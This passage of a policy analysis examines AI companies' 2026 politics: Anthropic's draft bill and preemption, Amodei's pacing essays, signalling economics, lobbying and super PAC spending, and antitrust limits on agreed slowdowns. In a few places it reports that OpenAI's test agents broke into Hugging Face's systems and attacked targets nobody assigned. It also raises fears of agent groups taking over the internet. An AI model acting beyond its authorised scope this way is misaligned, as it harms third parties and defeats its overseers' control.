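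The bill looks weak compared with Anthropic's earlier statements. Amodei had compared AI with aircraft, which manufacturers must prove safe before anyone can fly them. The bill would instead let a developer release a model unless the government proved it dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but Hashim notes that its bill does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The June proposal suggested standards, ratings and possibly licences for evaluators, partly to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

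Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, which is a reasonable point about a bill that has to pass Congress. But companies usually open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic asked for less than what two members of Congress had already proposed.

The bill would protect Anthropic mainly from the government. Officials had recently restricted one of Anthropic's models, and Hashim concluded that the company was trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. The usual charge of regulatory capture does not explain the bill, because weak rules and cheap audits would not keep anyone out of the market. Anthropic's interests still shape the law it asks for, but seeking this protection may also be a reasonable precaution, since a government that can block any model at will could use the threat to punish a company for its opinions.

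### Who may override the states

Preemption attracted the most criticism, partly because Anthropic's position had varied. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI while putting no federal law in place. That October he said he would prefer a single federal standard. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal, and should then override only state laws on the same narrow subjects.

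The October draft did not meet that test. It would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In return, it offered evaluators without licences and a blocking power that critics thought almost unusable. Hashim says it would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had helped to pass. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a developer than under existing law.

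Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc. Anthropic promised to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. The second role could matter a great deal to open-weight developers, because a state might demand a kill switch that they cannot provide.

Anthropic was not unusual in accepting preemption. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal plan so far but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September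 Senate draft combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. Anthropic may therefore have accepted preemption because it thought no federal law would pass without it.

It would also have saved Anthropic money, because a company that answers to one federal regulator needs fewer lawyers than one that answers to several states. Small developers would have saved very little because the state laws mostly exempt them. Most of the savings would have gone to Anthropic and its largest competitors. Those companies would probably have valued protection from stricter state laws in future even more than the savings.

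### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

Amodei took a firmer line on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel to an essay he had published in September. He set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier models' abilities. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be able to pass stricter rules on most subjects. Mowshowitz, who had been very critical in October, strongly agreed with him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

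By then, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and Senate Democrats were preparing a broad AI bill, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Anthropic therefore no longer needed to offer as much to Republicans who wanted preemption. Amodei may have changed his mind after the criticism, or he may have asked for what he already wanted once it looked achievable. The essay is at least consistent with the June proposal, so the October draft looks more like a departure from his position than a statement of it.

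The new principles go further than anything Anthropic had proposed before. According to Parekh, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, without waiting for a release. Government agencies or testers they licensed would examine the models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work in the laboratories with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank examiners work in banks. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train. Sacks's complaint about waiting for approval applies much better to this plan than to the June one.

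The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days. If a laboratory finished a new model every 120 days, it could use each model for research for 106 of those days under a 14-day wait, but for only 30 under a 90-day wait.

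A rule like this would fall mainly on the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A leader would gain less quickly from using its best model to build a better one, which should help companies trying to catch up. Amodei also rejects legal immunity for developers who comply with safety laws. He wants people to be able to sue a company that fails to take reasonable care, even if it has passed every test. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would more likely ask for that immunity.

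The way Amodei wants to pace AI development could still favour Anthropic over other large developers. In September he suggested either limiting the computation used for research on new abilities or holding back very capable models that lack good enough safeguards. He now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It would also reward Anthropic, which has put safety research at the centre of its business and uses it to recruit. If the agency based its standards on methods Anthropic already uses, Meta or xAI might have to spend months adopting them while Anthropic carried on. Congress could reduce this advantage by letting the agency judge how safe a model is without prescribing the developer's methods, but that would require better ways of measuring safety than anyone has yet.

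## Whether the companies' money and deals match their leaders' words

An executive loses almost nothing by calling for a strict law or predicting a disaster, so speeches are poor evidence of what the speaker believes. Spending, contracts and lost customers can be better evidence, but only if an insincere executive would have had good reason to avoid them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but who wants a somewhat different decision from the one the decision-maker would want.

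Suppose an AI executive knows how dangerous frontier models are on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official thinks every level is equally likely. The official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the executive wants them 0.1 stricter. If the official believed whatever number the executive gave, the executive would add 0.1 to the true one. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add more, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact numbers.

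A vague statement can still be believable. The executive can say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the official sets the rules at the middle of that range, 0.65 if above and 0.15 if below. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the executive wants rules of 0.4, which is halfway between those two settings. He therefore never gains by lying about which side of 0.3 the danger is on. If he wanted rules 0.25 or more above the danger level, the official could learn nothing from him.

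A leader who stands to gain a lot from a policy therefore conveys little by praising it, and more by speaking against his own interest. In the example, "below 0.3" is more precise than "above 0.3", and an executive who wants strict rules would rather not say it. For a similar reason, Huang's admission to senators that smugglers take Nvidia's chips to China deserves more weight than his earlier denials.

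Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how actions can persuade people when words cannot. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each year of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only 0.5, because he finds studying easier. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everybody else, the able worker studies and ends up with 1.25. The less able worker would end up with only 0.5 if he studied, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. Employers can then tell the two apart by their education, even if it taught nothing useful.

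Education works as a signal in this example because it costs the less able worker more. If it cost both workers 0.5 a year, both would study and employers couldn't use education to tell them apart, so an act can be expensive without being a costly signal.

We can apply this to a company by imagining a twin with the same products, customers and rivals, but whose leaders care only about profit. If the twin would have done the same thing, the act isn't evidence that the company's leaders believe what they say. For example, the twin would spend $20 million on politics to get a law worth $200 million.

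### What each company's business would predict

| Company | How it earns money | Position this predicts | Position its leaders have taken | Costly departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to AI developers everywhere | Open sales to China and few limits on AI development | Sell older chips to China and rely mainly on existing law | None clear |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Deny chips to Chinese rivals, burden open-weight models and keep its own duties light | Deny the chips and test all very capable models, its own included | Cut off Chinese-controlled customers and refused the Pentagon's terms |
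| Meta | Sells advertising, gives away some models and sells access to others | Deny chips to Chinese rivals, protect open releases and avoid delays | Keep export controls and reject mandatory review before release | None clear |
| OpenAI | Sells subscriptions and access to closed models | Much the same as for Anthropic | Outside testing, preemption of state laws and no curbs on open-weight models | Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |

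Nvidia's position is the easiest to predict from its business. In November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, which would add about a tenth to Nvidia's annual revenue at that rate. Nvidia can prosper without those sales, but it still has a strong financial reason to want them.

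Huang could act against Nvidia's financial interest by, for example, turning down Chinese sales that Washington had licensed, but he thinks those sales are good for America, so he has no reason to. The fact that he hasn't made such a sacrifice is therefore not evidence that he is insincere.

Meta's support for export controls fits its business interests, because Meta buys AI chips and does not sell them. A ban leaves more chips for American buyers and weakens the Chinese developers whose free models compete with Meta's. Meta loses some sales by releasing its own models openly, but the releases also lower the price that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and Meta's advertising revenue can cover the loss.

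OpenAI's pause in training was expensive, but it came after the company's own agents had broken into other companies' systems. A company in the same position that cared only about profit would probably have paused too, if only for fear of being sued over a second break-in. OpenAI also signed the July letter against restrictions on open-weight models, although such restrictions might have helped it sell closed ones. The signature is weak evidence of its motives, though, because signing a letter requires very little of a company.

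Based on the table, OpenAI and Anthropic should have almost the same politics, and both companies have asked for outside testing. But OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections, which is hard to explain by the companies' line of business alone.

### Lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk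 antitrust*).

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. About half of their lobbying spending since the start of 2024 came in 2026. Nvidia spent $90,000 in all of 2022 and now spends nearly fourteen times that amount in three months.

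These lobbying sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic, at its August rate of revenue, takes in $1.97 million in about 16 minutes, and Nvidia takes in $1.25 million in about a minute and a half. A company can spend that little on a cause without believing in it, so lobbying totals are almost useless as a test of sincerity. They do indicate how much each company thinks it could win or lose in Washington.

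The totals also cover many subjects. Meta lobbies on children's safety, privacy and advertising as well as AI, so its lead may have little to do with frontier models. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The forms list the subjects but do not require a company to state its position on them.

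Not all of the campaign donations were made to oppose regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong about this when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", a claim that covered both donations and lobbying.

### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to non-profits that can keep their donors secret. Much of that money went to two networks that were fighting each other. The report obscures this by presenting the donors as one small group buying influence over its own regulation, though that is a fair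 worry about how America pays for elections.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's.

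The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the non-profit at the network's centre (Anthropic, 2026). The group's aims included transparency rules for frontier models, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

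In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned that limit, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the group as backing congressional candidates. The limit may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

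Most of Public First Action's money came from other donors. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's $40 million is at most 40% of the total after the July gift. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). That is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion, so even a 1% stake would be worth nearly $10 billion.

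Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 and aimed them mainly at state elections, because state legislatures were passing most of the AI laws. Counts of spending on House and Senate races therefore leave out much of Meta's political spending. Focusing on the states fits Meta's interest in protecting open releases.

### What the money did in November 2026

In February, Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million during the year, according to Bloomberg Government. In April, it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). But Gage reports that by 6 November, federal filings showed the whole pro-industry side had spent only $27.9 million on candidates, while groups that wanted more regulation had spent $44.4 million. Stan cites a different tracker that gives a total of $79 million for both sides. Leading the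 Future had just over $20 million left.

Some of the difference may have gone to staff, state races or general advertising, and some may only have been pledged. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. An announcement of political funding is still only words, because the donors can change their minds, but it can frighten a candidate into silence before anyone spends a dollar.

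The announcement also prompted opponents to donate. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he had started giving to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared that Leading the Future's money would stop politicians from speaking. Some AI researchers also donated, including one at OpenAI. These donations are probably better evidence of what the donor believes than anything the companies spent, because an employee who owns shares may lose money if the candidate wins and gets no contract or favourable law in return.

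The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks' candidates did well in the primaries. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won so far and one had lost. Every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won. These records prove little, since any group can collect victories by backing favourites.

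In the general election, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost all of them, as Gage notes. The biggest was for the Senate in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First backed candidates of both parties, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost.

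That pattern suggests party mattered much more than AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress, so a network that backed Democrats was likely to look effective. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voters were also angry about data centres, and they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. But a voter who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion on frontier model testing. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

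The researcher Molly White told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Rivalry may well have made the fight nastier, but it does not explain why the two sides chose their policies. A federal testing law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic about equally, and two companies that sell similar products would normally lobby for similar rules. Rivalry would explain the split better if Anthropic expected testing to hurt OpenAI more because Anthropic already did more safety work. That is possible, but OpenAI has its own safety framework and has asked for outside tests too.

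Brockman's funding of Leading the Future fits OpenAI's policy better than it first appears to, because preemption is both one of the group's main aims and the most detailed part of OpenAI's plan.

### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it closed this route by banning any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region (Anthropic, 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). This was the first such ban by an American AI company, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

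An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. By February 2026 the company's estimate was "several hundred million dollars", according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The two figures may cover different periods, and both come from Anthropic, which has a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. The company's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion in late 2025, so $200 million to $300 million would have been 2% or 3% of it.

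Anthropic must have lost less profit than revenue, because turning a customer away saves some of the cost of running chips to answer requests. If it was short of computing power at the time, it could also have sold that capacity to another customer.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to ban sales of Claude to Chinese-controlled companies. One reason it gave was that these companies could train their own models on Claude's answers and then compete with American firms. A company that cared only about profit might have given up some sales to protect its technology. But OpenAI and Google faced the same danger and had not imposed such a ban, which suggests that it was not obviously good business. The ban also closely matches Amodei's argument about chips, since it would be strange to tell Nvidia to give up Chinese customers for the sake of security while selling Claude to the same companies.

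Anthropic gave up money it was already earning, which is the best evidence in the dispute that a leader means what he says about China. Its support for a chip ban is weaker evidence because a ban costs it no sales. But Amodei is asking Nvidia to stay out of a market that, by Huang's estimate, is worth more than a hundred times what Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic took a different kind of risk in its quarrel with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In his February statement, Amodei said that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the limits, and that it would not agree. In *Where things stand with the Department of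 War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had sent a letter confirming the label on 4 March, that the vast majority of customers were unaffected, and that the company would go to court.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will accept losses for some of their principles, because a company interested only in profit would probably have compromised with such a powerful customer. But the dispute was about military uses of AI, and a person can sincerely oppose autonomous weapons while exaggerating the dangers of selling chips or publishing models.

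### Why Nvidia and Anthropic still do business

On 18 November 2025, four months after Amodei called Huang's account of his motives an outrageous lie, Anthropic and Nvidia became partners. Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in the company and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud service, and could contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. At about 2 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, a gigawatt would run roughly 500,000 of them. Anthropic and Nvidia engineers would also adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's future designs to Claude.

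Nvidia and Anthropic can do business while their leaders disagree about politics, so their deals are not evidence that the public quarrel was a show. Nvidia makes money on each chip whatever Amodei thinks of its sales to China. If it refused to sell to Anthropic, Anthropic would buy more chips from Google and Amazon, two Nvidia competitors whose chips it already uses. If Anthropic boycotted Nvidia, Claude would have less computing power, and the boycott would not stop H200s from reaching China. Only the government can decide whether to stop those sales, so Huang and Amodei lobby the government while their companies keep trading with each other.

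Anthropic's purchases of Nvidia chips are also consistent with Amodei's case for a ban, because when chips are scarce, buyers in China can't get the ones Anthropic uses.

Nvidia's promise to invest $10 billion in Anthropic suggests that Huang has a higher opinion of the company as a business than his public remarks imply. An investor can disagree with a founder about jobs or safety and still expect the company to grow, but it would be odd to promise that much to a founder he considered reckless or dishonest. The investment was also modest for Nvidia, at less than 9% of its revenue in a single recent quarter, and some of the money would come back when Anthropic paid for computing.

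Nvidia's investment in Anthropic gives the two companies a partly shared interest. If the laws Anthropic supports shut out its competitors, Nvidia would get a share of the extra profit. But Nvidia would lose far more if those laws reduced the number of companies buying chips, so its opposition to them makes commercial sense.

At Davos, two months after the deal, Amodei condemned the H200 sales. Criticising an investor and supplier so strongly is riskier than criticising an unrelated company, particularly when the supplier has more orders than it can fill. His criticism is only slight evidence that he was sincere, though, because Anthropic had other suppliers and a signed agreement.

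### When a good reputation pays

A reputation for safety is worth money to Anthropic, so its sacrifices are hard to interpret. A bank or hospital may prefer to give its data to a company that seems careful. Researchers who worry about AI may also prefer to work there, and good researchers are scarce. The staff revolt that helped stop Brockman's second donation suggests that AI companies cannot easily ignore their employees on these questions.

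Suppose the ban on Chinese-controlled customers cost Anthropic $300 million a year. With annual revenue of $65 billion, the company could make up the loss with about 0.5% more business from customers who approved of its principles. Nobody outside the company can detect an effect that small. A sincere company and one that knew that looking sincere attracts customers would both have imposed the ban, so Spence's test cannot distinguish between them. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which made it look principled to many people who had never used Claude.

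Conduct that a company did not expect to become public is better evidence, because the company cannot have meant it to impress anyone. The little that has come out is unflattering. Anthropic asked for less in a leaked draft bill than in its public proposal. Huang already knew of the Megaspeed investigation when he told reporters there was no evidence of diversion. OpenAI's executives reportedly overrode their own staff's warnings about testing.

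## The dispute over slowing down and the White House accord of September 2026

AI leaders reached an agreement in September 2026 despite their public hostility. Within 17 days, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Huang rejected the idea on stage with President Trump on the phone, and both men signed the same statement of safety principles.

### The July petition

Some people at rival companies supported slowing down before Amodei wrote about it. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

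The petition said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors. A small fault in one model might then grow in the next before people could find it.

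The petition's signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the ability to pause later. This made the petition easy to sign, even for people who want to move fast now. Still, it shows that there is disagreement within companies as well as between them. Meta's chief scientist signed it two weeks before Zuckerberg wrote that even a month's delay could cause America to lose its lead.

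### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

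Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

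Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and only one bound Anthropic. In that step, the company promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like the access an employee has. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

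Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Anthropic's binding promise to host evaluators does not slow it down, because it can host them while working at full speed. The promised slowdown starts only when competitors agree to it. In June, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, and that pausing alone would merely "change who the front-runner is". That is a reasonable argument for a conditional offer, but a company that expected its rivals to refuse could make the same offer without expecting to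 slow down. Anthropic first placed a small limit on its own pace in late November, when it adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose two developers share a market of $100 billion a year equally. If one holds back a new model for three months while the other does not, it might lose a fifth of its customers, worth $10 billion a year. If both hold back, customers have no reason to switch. Each developer would therefore accept a joint delay but refuse to delay alone. But the companies can accept a joint delay because it leaves their customers without a better alternative, and antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict customers' choices in this way.

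*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains how a joint pause could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example of the second group, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

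The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. There is little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

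A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. An engineers' society once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the dangers fall largely on people who aren't customers. Even so, a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of ability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

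Amodei asked for less than that. He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions and said that officials need not take part in them, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). This was probably the least popular part of his plan. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

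Wanting both a waiver and a law is consistent, because the waiver would let companies act while Congress was still writing the law. But the critics are right to prefer the law. It would bind companies that did not volunteer, and people outside the industry would set its terms.

Companies may not need a waiver for much of what Amodei wants. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate in November over whether existing law was enough. Companies can already ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer does not stop private parties from suing. Sharing test methods or accident reports also carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. The waiver therefore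 matters most for the part of the plan that would slow companies down.

By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

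These statements seem weak evidence of a conspiracy, because competitors can publicly express the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. Altman's remark is the more awkward of the two because it helps the consumers' case if he meant that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals without permission. It was harmless if he meant that OpenAI would slow down by itself. Whatever the court decides, a company's lawyers now have a concrete reason to advise against joining any slowdown.

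### The responses to Amodei's essay

Altman and Musk both publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, even though Musk had sued Altman and OpenAI, and OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against candidates whom Anthropic's allies supported. Their agreement suggests that personal hostility did not determine these positions. In July, Hassabis had asked for outside tests of frontier models.

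Commercial interest explains the pattern a little better. An agreed slowdown would spare OpenAI and Anthropic some of the cost of competing with each other, and it would give Musk's company time to catch up. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if its largest customers trained new models less often. However, these incentives would exist even if each man believed what he said.

On 14 September, Huang was discussing Amodei's proposals on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump telephoned, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump dismissed AI's dangers as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Trump suggested that a slowdown might serve political forces or China. According to 董, Huang replied that Trump was right and that they would not let it happen, and the audience applauded. Trump also said the industry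 needed to be careful and take suitable safety measures. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, saw an "increasingly clear rejection of AI doomerism" by both men.

The call is poor evidence of what Huang believes, because few executives would contradict a president in front of an audience, and this president also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Huang's other remarks that day were milder. He acknowledged an Anthropic whistleblower's courage but said the panic offered people a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

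He repeated his general position the next day without the president on the line. At Dreamforce, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei and then Huang in the same keynote. Stanciuc reported that Amodei asked the audience to imagine a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record when a rival has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. Amodei thought the carmaker should respond by examining its own record. In arguing against new laws, Huang advised companies to pause if they lose control.

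Both men therefore accept that a company should sometimes stop. Huang's rule works only if the company notices in time that it has lost control. OpenAI did not notice in time; according to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Amodei has the better argument on this point because his proposal to slow down in advance allows for a company failing to notice.

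Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, objected for a different reason. He said the large laboratories were using fear to bend competition rules and "dictate the terms for everyone else", and he called the plan a "cartel by any other name". A slowdown that restrained only the most capable models, as Amodei had suggested in August, ought to help a smaller company like Cohere. But the large laboratories would also write common safety standards, and if governments and big businesses bought only from companies that met them, Cohere would have to follow its competitors' rules. Gomez's objection is therefore a strong argument against private standard-setting but a much weaker one against slowing down.

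In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, also asked who should be in charge. He believes Amodei is sincere but does not think the industry can police itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it.

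He was also worried about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that, works at the next desk and has the same skills will eventually apply to work there. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from its investors. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

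This is the best criticism of the one step Anthropic took alone. Amodei had partly anticipated it, since he wanted governments to make such access compulsory. Until a government does, the evaluators know that Anthropic can end the arrangement when a report embarrasses it.

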